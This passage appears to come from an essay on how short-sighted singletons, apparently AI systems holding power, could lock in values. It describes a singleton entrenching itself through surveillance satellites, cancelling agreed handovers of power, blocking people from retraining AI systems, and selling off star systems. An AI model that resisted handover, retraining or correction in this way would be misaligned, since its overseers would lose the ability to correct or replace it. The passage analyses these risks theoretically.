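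A singleton with a moving ten-year window would refuse the spending every year, but in this example it would still last 1,000 years on average because its yearly risk is already low. It would always want to survive the next ten years, and some of its measures for doing so, such as satellites that watch for rebellion, would keep working after that. It could therefore reach escape velocity without planning more than a decade ahead. MacAskill makes a similar point about human rulers, who may entrench their power for a short time and then see strong reason to do so for a little longer.

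Such a singleton would also be hard to retire. It might agree today to hand over power in eleven years, since that is outside its window, but want to cancel the agreement a year or two later. People would have to make the handover irreversible while the singleton was still indifferent to it. A singleton with a fixed deadline would have no reason to break an agreement to hand over power after that deadline, but it would also have no reason to arrange a handover. If nobody else arranged one, its enforcement machines might go on carrying out its last orders after it had stopped caring about the results.

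*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how short-sighted institutions might lock in values by accident. They deal with urgent and emotional issues first, lose their capacity for long-term planning, and leave the values of 2026 in the AI systems that allocate resources. By 2050 those systems could be working against what people then want. People can avoid this as long as they can retrain the systems, but a singleton could stop them.

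A singleton could do permanent damage in only a few years in power. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's total output over a few minutes or hours could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. A singleton whose deadline is next year has no use for those star systems, so it might sell the rights to them for some trivial benefit this year, as the one-step agent sold its wage for a penny. If star systems are easy to defend, the buyers could still hold them billions of years after the deadline.
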